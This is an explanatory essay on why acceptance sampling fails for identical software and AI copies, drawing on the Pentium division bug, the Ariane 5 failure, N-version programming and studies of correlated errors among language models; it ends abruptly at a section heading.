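# Why acceptance sampling fails for identical AI copies, and which reliability methods carry over

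## How acceptance sampling works and what it assumes

Acceptance sampling is a statistical method for deciding whether to accept a batch of manufactured goods, called a lot, after testing only a few of them. An inspector draws a random sample from the lot, counts the defective units, and accepts the lot if the count is within a limit set in advance. Engineers in the American Bell telephone system developed the method in the 1920s, and manufacturers and their customers still use it.

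Acceptance sampling works because the units of a product differ from one another. Copies of an AI model, like copies of any computer program, are identical: a company trains one set of weights, the numbers that fix how the model behaves, and runs it on many machines. If one copy has a defect, they all have it, so testing more copies yields almost no new information. The input does change from one use to the next. It includes everything a copy receives on one occasion: the request, its context and the state of its surroundings. Reliability engineers, who estimate how often systems fail, met this problem in ordinary software long before language models existed, and they sampled occasions of use instead of units. Whether this approach carries over to AI depends on assumptions that are easiest to see in industrial acceptance sampling.

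### From telephone parts to ammunition

Western Electric, which made AT&T's telephone equipment, already inspected by sample in some form in the early twentieth century. According to *Introduction Historical Background*, a textbook chapter on the origins of quality control, the physicist Walter Shewhart began studying the company's inspection records in 1924. He assumed that nobody can repeat an action exactly, so all manufactured products vary to some degree. His colleague Harold Dodge wanted to know how many samples an inspector needed to take from a lot, and began drawing up tables, later with Harry Romig. Their first joint paper, *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), used probability theory to protect the buyer from defective material at the lowest inspection cost.

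Twelve years later, Dodge and Romig (1941) published the full tables in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, which set out the reasoning that Bell engineers had used since 1924. The buyer names a share of defective pieces that would be intolerable in a lot, and a small probability of accepting such a lot by bad luck. Dodge and Romig set this probability, called the consumer's risk, at 10%. The producer runs the opposite risk, that a lot of normal quality is rejected because the sample happens to contain too many of its few defective pieces.

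One of their examples shows how the two risks trade off in a lot of 1,000 pieces, where the intolerable level is 3% defective and the factory's normal output is 0.45% defective. An inspector who tests 75 pieces and allows no defects holds the consumer's risk at 10%, but rejects 28.7% of normal lots. Testing 170 pieces and allowing two defects gives the consumer the same protection and cuts the producer's risk to 4.2%. In the Bell procedure, inspectors then examined every remaining piece of a lot that failed, so the plan with the smaller sample required more inspections on average, 340 per lot against 205.

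American industry was slow to adopt the new statistical methods. By 1937 only a dozen or so mass-production industries used them in normal operation, and wider use came only with the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, explains the need for sampling using the example of bullets, since testing every bullet would leave none to ship and testing none could let duds reach the battlefield. Dodge and Romig completed a set of tables for Army Ordnance in 1942. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the Army's tables, the Navy's tables and the work of a statistical research group at Columbia University were merged in 1950 into a single military standard, Mil. Std. 105A. The 1963 revision, 105D, became an American national standard in 1971 and, with minor changes, the international standard ISO 2859 in 1974. The current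 version, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds, among other changes, rules for skipping the inspection of some lots when a supplier has a good record.

### One plan worked through

Suppose a buyer receives a lot of 1,000 lamps. Under the ISO tables reproduced in QCADVISOR's *Single Sampling Plan for Normal Inspection (ISO 2859-1)* (2023), the buyer inspects a sample of 80 from a lot of 501 to 1,200 units at the usual inspection level. Buyer and seller must also agree on an acceptance quality limit, the worst average share of defective units that still counts as satisfactory. If they settle on 1%, the buyer accepts the lot if the sample contains at most two defective lamps and otherwise rejects it.

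How good is this plan? The answer depends on the true share of defective lamps, *p*, which the buyer does not know. The chance of acceptance is the chance of drawing zero, one or two defective lamps in 80 draws, and the binomial formula in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a companion chapter of the same textbook, makes it the sum of three terms:

(1 − p)^80 + 80 × p × (1 − p)^79 + 3,160 × p² × (1 − p)^78

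The figure 3,160 is the number of ways to pick two lamps out of 80. For a lot with 1% defective the terms come to 0.448, 0.362 and 0.144, so the plan accepts such a lot about 95% of the time. For a lot with 5% defective the sum is about 0.23. Other values of *p* fill in the rest:

| Defective units in the lot | Chance that the plan accepts it |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 2% | 78% |
| 3% | 57% |
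| 5% | 23% |
| 6.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |

(The binomial formula treats the lamps as output from a steady process. For an isolated lot of exactly 1,000, the formula for drawing without replacement gives 96% and 22% in place of 95% and 23%.)

A graph of these values is the plan's operating characteristic curve, which NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes as the primary tool for studying a plan. The curve shows both the producer's risk and the consumer's. A producer who delivers at the agreed 1% will still have about one lot in twenty rejected. A lot with 5% defective, five times the agreed limit, will be accepted nearly one time in four, and the chance of acceptance drops to the customary 10% only when about 6.5% of the lamps are defective. A larger sample makes the curve steeper and protects both sides better, but it requires testing more lamps.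 The military and ISO standards also protect the buyer over a series of deliveries. Under the 1963 rules, two rejections in any five consecutive lots moved the supplier to a stricter plan.

The curve describes how the plan treats lots of every possible quality, but it does not give the quality of the particular lot being inspected. NIST emphasizes this, as did Dodge and Romig, who used the number of defects in a sample to decide what the inspector should do next, not to estimate how good the lot was. A decision is enough for a buyer of lamps, but people who rely on a piece of software usually also want an estimate of how likely it is to fail them.

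### What the curve takes for granted

The calculation rests on assumptions so natural for lamps and bullets that they are easy to miss.

First, the units have to differ. Dodge and Romig wanted each lot to be as uniform as possible in its origin, with the same raw materials and manufacturing conditions, but by uniform product they meant product in which every piece had the same *probability* of being defective. Some pieces still came out good and others bad, because of the small variations that Shewhart had taken as a starting point. If all 1,000 lamps were identical, the lot would be either 0% or 100% defective, and testing one lamp would show which.

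Acceptance sampling also assumes that a defect belongs to the unit itself. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), the text of standard 105D, defines a defect as any failure of the unit of product to conform to its specified requirements. A lamp that gives less than the minimum light on the test bench is defective whether it is later used in a kitchen or a railway station. The inspector can therefore judge the rest of the lot from the sample without knowing who will use the lamps, or for what.

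Acceptance sampling also assumes a random sample. Dodge and Romig described this as drawing from a bowl of numbered chips, one for each piece in the lot, after mixing them thoroughly. An inspector who tests only the pieces on top of the crate can't use the binomial formula, because those pieces may come from one shift or one machine. If a lot has layers of differing quality, both the Bell tables and the military standard call for a random draw from each layer in proportion to its size.

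The last assumption concerns the test. Dodge and Romig supposed that inspection never overlooks a defect. Real inspectors do, and the ISO standard now has a clause on inspection errors. More important for what follows, every unit undergoes the same test. The specification fixes the voltage or the gauge, so any difference between results must come from the units. If every cartridge in a lot misfires in severe cold, the lot would still pass inspection at room temperature, however many rounds the inspector fired. Acceptance sampling checks whether the factory built the product to specification. It holds the specification constant and leaves the designer to judge whether it is right for the places where people will use the product.

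### Copies in place of units

Suppose now that the lot consists of 1,000 copies of one deterministic program. If the inspector gives 80 of them the same input, including the same internal state, all 80 will produce the same output, so either every copy in the lot fails on that input or none does. Zhao notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) that a design fault in a frozen deterministic program acts systematically on a fixed input.

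Because the copies are identical, the share of defective ones is either 0% or 100%. Only the two end points of the operating characteristic curve apply, and there a sample of one copy works as well as a sample of 80. The curve is drawn to show how a sampling plan treats lots between those extremes, which cannot exist here. For inspection, a million copies of a release therefore count as a single item. The rules for a series of deliveries don't help much either, because the next release is a different program and nothing guarantees that it comes from a process with the same steady defect rate.

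For software, the graph's horizontal axis can be redefined as the share of *inputs* on which the program fails, but the inspector must then vary the inputs rather than the copies. Suppose the inspector picks one input at random and runs it on 80 copies. The copies are identical, so they all pass or all fail. If the program fails on 5% of inputs, the chance of acceptance is 95%, compared with 23% for the same number of tests on lamps. If it fails on 10% of inputs, the figures are 90% and 1%. If the inspector instead runs 80 separately drawn inputs on a single copy and accepts at most two failures, the chances of acceptance match the original curve exactly.

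The difference grows with more tests. Suppose a program always fails on 1% of inputs, and two teams have 1,000 runs each.

- The first team draws ten inputs and runs each of them on 100 copies. Each input has a 99% chance of being harmless, so the chance that all ten are harmless is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Nine times out of ten, the team sees 1,000 successes and no failure.
- The second team draws 1,000 inputs and runs each of them once, on one copy. The chance of seeing no failure is 0.99^1,000, about 0.004%, or one in 23,000.

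On average, both teams will record ten failed runs, so the two plans could look equivalent. But the first team's failures come in blocks of 100 or not at all, so its 1,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. A reader who saw only the total could not tell that the results were grouped this way.

The result is exact only for deterministic programs on sound hardware. A language model whose output is partly random may fail an input on one run and pass it on the next, and a faulty processor can make one copy behave differently from the others. When the output is random, repeated runs on the same input give more information about that input but none about untested inputs.

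Software also changes the reason for sampling. Inspectors test only a sample of bullets because testing a bullet uses it up. Testing doesn't use up a program, and one copy can serve for every test, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a model that reads free text has far more.

### Drawing inputs as inspectors drew lamps

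To draw inputs at random, testers need to know how probable each one is. They did not need this for lamps, because every lamp in the lot counted equally. Inputs occur with very different frequencies, and a fault that affects an everyday request matters more than one that affects a request nobody makes. The operational profile is reliability engineers' term for the probability of each kind of input or demand in real use, where a demand is one occasion on which the system must act.

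They also need a counterpart to the inspector's gauge, called an oracle, which is a procedure for deciding whether a given output was a failure. An oracle may be a formula that gives the right answer, a written specification, or a person who judges the output. Zhao distinguishes the oracle's verdict from the actual failure, because an oracle can miss real failures and can also mark acceptable outputs as wrong.

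With these two pieces in hand, the share of defective units has a natural successor. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on the next demand drawn from the operational profile. For a deterministic program and an accurate oracle it is a sum over all inputs *x*:

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of the input in the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on that input and 0 if it does not. F(x) is fixed for each input, so the only randomness in the formula is in which input comes next, which P(x) describes. Zhao takes the measure from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, where it covers only dangerous failures, but the same sum works for any clearly defined failure. The 1% in the example of the two teams is a probability of failure on demand if the teams drew their inputs from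 the operational profile. If they had drawn evenly from a list of test cases, it would only measure how often the program fails on that list.

The same program can therefore be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, whereas whether a lamp is defective does not depend on who buys it. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. On a simple weighted average, a user whose questions resembled the two sets equally often would meet an error 27% of the time. If nine in ten questions resembled the easier set and the rest resembled the harder one, the figure would be about 13%, even though only P(x) has changed.

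A count of faults can't replace this weighting, because faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. In a study of nine large IBM software products that Zhao discusses, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

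The binomial formula applies to inputs as it did to lamps if testers draw their demands independently from the operational profile, keep the program and its configuration fixed, reset it between demands and judge every output correctly. Any of these conditions can fail, and running more tests does not correct the problem. A thousand more tests from the wrong profile give a more precise estimate of the failure rate under that profile, not under the operational one. A biased oracle stays biased however many outputs it judges. Tests that resemble one another, such as the hundred runs of each input in the first team's plan, provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

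The most important difference between sampling units and sampling inputs is the population being sampled. Dodge and Romig's lot was finite and in one place, so a clerk could number every piece and write the numbers on chips for drawing. Future inputs don't exist yet, so someone has to describe them in advance, from records of past use or knowledge of the task, and assign them probabilities. That may be feasible for a machine with one narrow job, but it is much less clear that anyone can do it for a model that answers whatever its users type. If testers must sample inputs, they therefore face the same question with a processor sold in 1994 as with a language model in 2026, which is whether they can sample inputs the way inspectors sampled units.

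## The Pentium division fault of 1994: one defect in every chip

Intel's Pentium processor, introduced in 1993, occasionally divided incorrectly. In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a number theorist at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed errors in his work on prime numbers and traced them to the division of 1 by 824,633,702,441. Shirriff (2024) reports in *Intel's $475 million error* that Nicely got the same wrong answer on three Pentium computers and the right one on older machines. Testing a second and third Pentium was useful because a single wrong answer could have come from a damaged chip, but once three agreed, testing more would have taught him almost nothing.

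The fault was in the design, so virtually every Pentium Intel had shipped had it. Gwennap (1994), in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, an article for the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, put the number of chips at four to five million. Intel's engineers had found the error a few months before Nicely and were preparing a corrected version, but had not told customers.

### Five wrong entries in a table

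The Pentium does long division in base four. At each step it picks the next digit of the answer, multiplies the divisor by that digit, subtracts the result and carries the remainder forward. To pick digits quickly, it looks them up in a built-in table of 2,048 entries, using the leading binary digits of the divisor and the current remainder. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0. When the chip reads one of these, it subtracts nothing instead of twice the divisor, and Edelman (1997) shows in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that later steps can never make up the loss. Intel blamed a script that had left the entries out. Shirriff, who read the table off the chip under a microscope, found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and suspects a mathematical mistake in drawing the table's boundary.

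Errors were extremely rare, even though five of the table's 2,048 entries were bad, because the chip could reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only with certain divisors. In binary, these divisors begin with one of five patterns, followed by at least six ones in a row. In decimal, they lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or just below one of these numbers multiplied or divided by a power of two. The best-known example is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, where the divisor is one less than 3 × 2^20. Dividing these numbers and multiplying the answer by 3,145,727 should give 4,195,835 again, but a faulty Pentium gives 4,195,579.

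Even with a dangerous divisor, the answer is usually right, because the error also depends on the dividend. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, worked out Intel's method from the errors users had reported. In a newsgroup post, *Glaring FDIV bug in Pentium!* (Coe, 1994), he attributed more than 95% of the errors to divisors in five narrow bands, one of which runs from about 2.9999914 up to 3. Roughly one in 200,000 divisions by numbers in these bands failed. From the widths Coe gave, a divisor with random binary digits has about a 1 in 47,000 chance of falling into one of the bands. Multiplying the two figures gives about one error in 9.3 billion random divisions, which is very close to the rate Intel published.

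### Testing chips and testing divisions

If an inspector had taken 80 Pentiums from the production line and divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 on each, all 80 would have failed, but they would have passed on almost any other division. No sampling plan could have separated good chips from bad, because every chip had the same defect.

Unlike the Pentium fault, an earlier fault in Intel's 386 processor varied from chip to chip. Some early 386s multiplied wrongly at particular temperatures, voltages and speeds because the circuit had too little electrical margin. Intel could therefore sort the chips, and Shirriff describes how it marked the bad ones as suitable only for 16-bit software and sold them for that purpose.

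Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, offers an explanation for why Intel's tests before release missed the fault. Testers commonly try to exercise every part of a design that data can reach. If the engineers believed that division could never reach the five table entries, nobody would have written a test for them. Pratt thought that random inputs had a better chance of hitting such a spot. Edelman favours a test program by the mathematician William Kahan, which concentrates on numbers near the table's boundaries, where mistakes are most likely. Such a program is good at finding faults, but it can't show how often users will meet them, because it selects divisions by difficulty rather than frequency.

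### Two estimates of the same fault

Intel's white paper *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994) estimated how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer. Intel assumed that every pattern of binary digits was equally likely in both dividend and divisor, which gave one error in about nine billion divisions. It also assumed that a typical spreadsheet user makes 1,000 divisions a day. At that rate, a user would get an error about once every nine million days, or about 24,700 years, although Intel's published figure was 27,000 years.

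The error rate per division was well founded for the random binary digits Intel had assumed, but people don't divide numbers like that. Gwennap reports that the company ran more than a trillion test cases, which at this rate would produce over 100 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

On 12 December, the day IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, IBM Research (1994) published a rival estimate based on sums in dollars and cents. Most decimal fractions have no exact binary form, so a computer stores a close approximation. If a user subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, the screen shows 3.0, but the stored number is just under 3, which makes it a dangerous divisor. IBM's researchers added and subtracted random amounts of money, multiplied and divided short decimals, and counted how often the result had one of the dangerous bit patterns. The rates ranged from one in 3,000 to one in 250,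 and the researchers settled on one in 1,000. They then assumed that one dividend in 100,000 would trigger an error with such a divisor. Multiplying the two rates gives one error in 100 million divisions.

IBM also assumed much heavier use. It estimated that a Pentium recalculating a spreadsheet does nearly 4,700 divisions a second, so a user who recalculates for 15 minutes a day would do 4.2 million divisions daily. At one error per 100 million divisions, that user would get an error every 24 days.

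The two published waiting times, nine million days and 24 days, differ by a factor of 375,000. Each company had changed two things at once, and combining their assumptions the other way round shows how much each contributes:

| Chance of an error per division | 1,000 divisions a day | 4.2 million divisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion (random binary digits) | 9 million days, or 24,700 years | 2,100 days, or 6 years |
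| 1 in 100 million (IBM's decimal sums) | 100,000 days, or 270 years | 24 days |

Moving down a column shortens the wait by a factor of 90, and moving across a row shortens it by a factor of 4,200. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how much people divide, which doesn't depend on the chip. The factor of 90 comes mainly from the divisors. In IBM's calculations, a dangerous divisor turned up once in 1,000 divisions, compared with once in 47,000 for random digits. IBM's more pessimistic assumption about dividends roughly doubled the difference. In the previous section's terms, the companies agreed on which inputs fail but used different operational profiles.

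### Why repeating a division is not a new trial

Gwennap's main objection was to the figure of 4.2 million divisions. Most of the numbers in a spreadsheet stay the same when it recalculates, so the chip mostly repeats divisions it has already done. The fault is deterministic, so a given pair of numbers either always divides correctly or always fails, and repeating a division adds no new chance of error. Gwennap invited readers to imagine a spreadsheet that contains 4.2 million different numbers in a day.

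A spreadsheet with 5,000 divisions that recalculates once a second for 15 minutes makes the chip perform 4.5 million divisions, but only 5,000 of them are different. At IBM's figure for the error rate, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 fails is one in 20,000. If all 4.5 million were different, it would be about one in 23. If the user entered entirely new figures every morning, the average wait for a first error would be 20,000 days, or 55 years, rather than the 22 days calculated by counting every division as different.

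The average number of wrong divisions is the same either way, because a bad pair in the sheet produces 900 wrong results in one sitting. IBM's multiplication therefore gave the right long-run count of wrong results, but IBM presented it as a waiting time, which was wrong. The first team in the earlier example, which ran each of ten inputs on 100 copies, had the same problem. Repeating an input on one machine adds as little information as repeating it on many. Dwyer, comparing hardware with software reliability, therefore measures software failures per million *unique* executions. Repeats can be counted as one execution as long as the whole input is the same, including anything the program remembers from earlier runs.

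Gwennap also criticised IBM's rate per division. IBM had left out whole numbers, which are the most common numbers in everyday arithmetic and can't directly trigger the fault as divisors. Since nobody could model the true mix of numbers in real work, Gwennap said only that one in 100 million was "likely to be an extreme upper bound". He added that many more users would have noticed errors if they were as common as IBM claimed.

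That last argument is weaker than it looks. The chip gives no sign that a division has gone wrong, so users who don't know the right answer are unlikely to notice an error, and by Gwennap's own account more than 80% of the errors fall beyond the sixth digit, where few people would look. Better evidence comes from Wolfram Research, which routinely tests each version of its mathematics program Mathematica on a large set of calculations. Its *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) reports no natural occurrence of the fault in those tests. But Mathematica often rearranges a formula before putting numbers into it, so its divisions differ from those of a spreadsheet, and the result applies mainly to people who use Mathematica.

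Both companies had a commercial interest in their estimates. IBM sold the PowerPC, a competing processor, and Gwennap called its halt on shipments a marketing ploy. *Intel's Handling of Bug Is Real Problem*, an editorial in the same newsletter, Microprocessor Report, observed that Intel wanted the fault to look as insignificant as possible. Tests by the magazine PC Week gave a third estimate, which fell between theirs. They suggested that people who often divide large numbers could meet an error as often as once every 44 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Both IBM, Intel Off on Error Rate* (1994).

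### One chip, many failure rates

For many users neither estimate was relevant, because word processors and most other programs of the time never used the faulty part of the chip. Their failure rate was zero. Engineering programs could perform 100 million divisions a day, which even at Intel's rate per division means an error every three months. A mathematician who ran nine billion divisions a day would get about one wrong answer daily.

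The rate per division varied just as widely. Pratt started a program with only the number 1 and had it add, subtract, multiply and divide at random, feeding the results back in. Twelve errors occurred in 50 million divisions, or about one in four million. This was a single run of an artificial program, but its rate is 25 times the one that Gwennap had called an extreme upper bound. Pratt then made "bruised" integers by subtracting one millionth from whole numbers below 100, to imitate the small rounding errors that arithmetic leaves behind. About one in 400 divisions of these numbers was wrong by at least one part in a million. For example, 4.999999 ÷ 14.999999 should be 0.33333329, but the Pentium gave 0.333329. The same chip failed more than 20 million times as often on bruised integers as on random digits, so an upper bound on its failure rate holds only for the kinds of work the bound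 was meant to include.

Since every chip had the flaw, Intel tried to decide which customers needed a new one. At first it replaced the processor for callers who said they did heavy numerical work, and tried to talk the others out of a replacement. Pratt writes that this was an unreliable way to identify genuine need. A week after IBM's announcement, Intel offered every owner a new chip. Gwennap had expected the replacement programme to cost less than $10 million, but Intel replaced millions of chips and took a $475 million write-off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* (1997). Programmers found a cheaper remedy in software that checked each divisor before dividing. If the divisor could trigger the flaw, the software multiplied it and the dividend by a constant, which avoided the error without changing the answer.

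Faults in ordinary software also range from ones that matter to ones that hardly ever show. The 5,000-year faults mentioned earlier come from a study by Ed Adams at IBM. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) reports that about 2% of the faults in Adams's study caused most of the failures. The Pentium fault would be rarer than Adams's 5,000-year faults on Intel's estimate, but on IBM's estimate any customer would want it fixed at once. Even rare faults cause frequent failures across enough copies. If five million machines ran continuously with one 5,000-year fault in each, their owners would together see about 1,000 failures a year.

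Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warned that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. The Pentium was an unusually easy case because Coe's bands described nearly all the inputs that fail. An engineer who knew how often a program's divisors fell into these bands could estimate the program's error rate without running any tests. Most software has no such description of its failing inputs, so a tester can only measure the product's failure rate in a particular use.

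## The Ariane 5 failure of 1996: why a second identical copy did not help

The European rocket Ariane 5 reused navigation software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, then broke up and exploded. Two identical units ran the navigation software so that one could take over if the other failed, but both shut down for the same reason, about a twentieth of a second apart.

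### A number too large for its place

Each unit, called an inertial reference system, measured the rocket's orientation and motion, which the main computer used to steer. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault lay in the software that aligns the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a feature that let the launch team resume quickly after a late halt in the countdown. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they preferred not to change software that worked.

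During the flight, the alignment software kept calculating a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. It converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed safely below the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert.

The engineers had identified seven variables that might grow too large and cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the computer. They believed that these three had either a physical limit or a wide safety margin, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data.

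Even then, the error need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, which makes sense if the hardware has broken and a working backup is ready. But as the Board pointed out, the hardware of both units was still working when they shut down. The backup, which had made the same calculation, shut down first, 36.7 seconds after ignition. The active unit then shut down too and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

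### The test that nobody ran

The supplier had rigorously tested the unit against environmental stresses, even beyond those expected on Ariane 5. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. Engineers could have run a realistic test on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight. The Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault.

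The engineers missed another chance to find the fault when they simulated complete flights. They had planned to include the real units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they regarded the units as already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, lists simulating real trajectories on the units' electronics among the corrective measures.

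Ariane 4's flights in effect tested this software, but only under Ariane 4's operational profile, in which the fatal inputs practically never occurred. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have made the software any safer for Ariane 5. Testing more units on an Ariane 4 trajectory would not have helped either, because they would all have passed. A test of a single unit on an Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault.

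### What a backup protects against

Backups work well against broken hardware. Suppose a worn part stops a unit on one flight in 1,000. If two units fail independently, both will fail on one flight in 1,000 × 1,000, or one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if one unit's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing.

When two copies of the same software receive the same inputs, they always fail together. If the software fails on one flight in 1,000, both copies fail on that flight, so the probability of losing both is still one in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because several components fail for one shared reason. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) write in *Modelling software design diversity* that copying a component also copies its design faults. A shared fault can also stop a whole fleet of vehicles at once.

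Voting among three units can fail in the same way. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, consider a system of three units, two of which run identical software on the same inputs. The two identical units succeed or fail together, so when their software is wrong, they outvote the third unit even if it is right.

Identical copies can still help if their inputs differ. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, in which two copies of the software ran slightly out of step on separate machines. The pair survived 82% of the failures caused by software, because many faults appear only in a particular memory state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. On Ariane 5, both units were measuring the same flight, so a small difference in timing could not have kept either from failing as the speed continued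 to rise.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

An obvious remedy for a fault shared by both copies is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task, which engineers call N-version programming. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Airbus uses different software versions in the flight controls of the A320. Boeing decided against this for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have limited the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements.

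Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar signals whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

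Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right output more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, we would expect about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and two from the University of California at Irvine also failed on all 71.

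Some of these failures came from the same mistake in reasoning. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They also stressed that they had tested only one fairly small program and that their result did not mean N-version programming was useless.

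Majority voting among different versions still helped considerably. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson considered every possible group of three versions, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. Part of this gain probably came from outvoting bad programs, since one version accounted for about half of all the failures. Results also varied widely, and some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions.

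### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model shows why even perfectly separate teams produce versions that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and colleagues explain the model by defining the difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(x), as the chance that a newly written version will fail on it. This chance depends on both the task and how teams develop the versions.

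For any one input, the model does assume independence. If θ(x) is 0.1, two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over the operational profile. By the definition of variance, this average has two parts:

probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

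The first part is what we would expect if failures were independent. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it adds to the number of joint failures.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on an average of one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. In the model, both versions fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so they fail together on one input in 10,000. Two identical copies would fail together on one input in 1,000. Separate versions therefore fail together a tenth as often as identical copies, but a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

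Once one version has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the chance that the other version fails too rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten. How much diversity helps therefore depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In every row below, a single version fails on one input in 1,000 on average:

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Chance that two versions both fail |
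|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, every version fails on the same few inputs, so a second version does not help. Ariane 5 might have come close to this case even with two separately written programs. The specification left out the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any error, so a second team would have worked from the same omission and the same harmful instruction.

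Teams can do better than the model predicts if they find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages. They replaced the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two teams' difficulties, which is negative if the inputs that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other. The versions would then fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, since estimating it would take many versions written by each method.

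### Different language models, similar mistakes

Developers of AI systems try the same remedy when they let several language models vote or have one model check another's answers. The models come from different companies, but they learn from overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

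These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often two models fail on the same question. Agreement on a wrong answer still matters for voting and checking, because it looks like confirmation, whereas different wrong answers would reveal a problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models because it marks their errors as correct when it makes the same errors.

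However, random picking is a generous baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and models could choose them often without having anything else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks, and used patterns in the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts to estimate how different the two models in each pair were. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means that two models always make the same mistakes, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different ones 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models therefore looks promising, although even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain,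 and the study did not test whether combining such models gives better answers.

The benefit of voting also depends on how good the models are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to shared errors, but a vote that weights weak and strong models equally can score below the best model even without shared errors.

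### Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers

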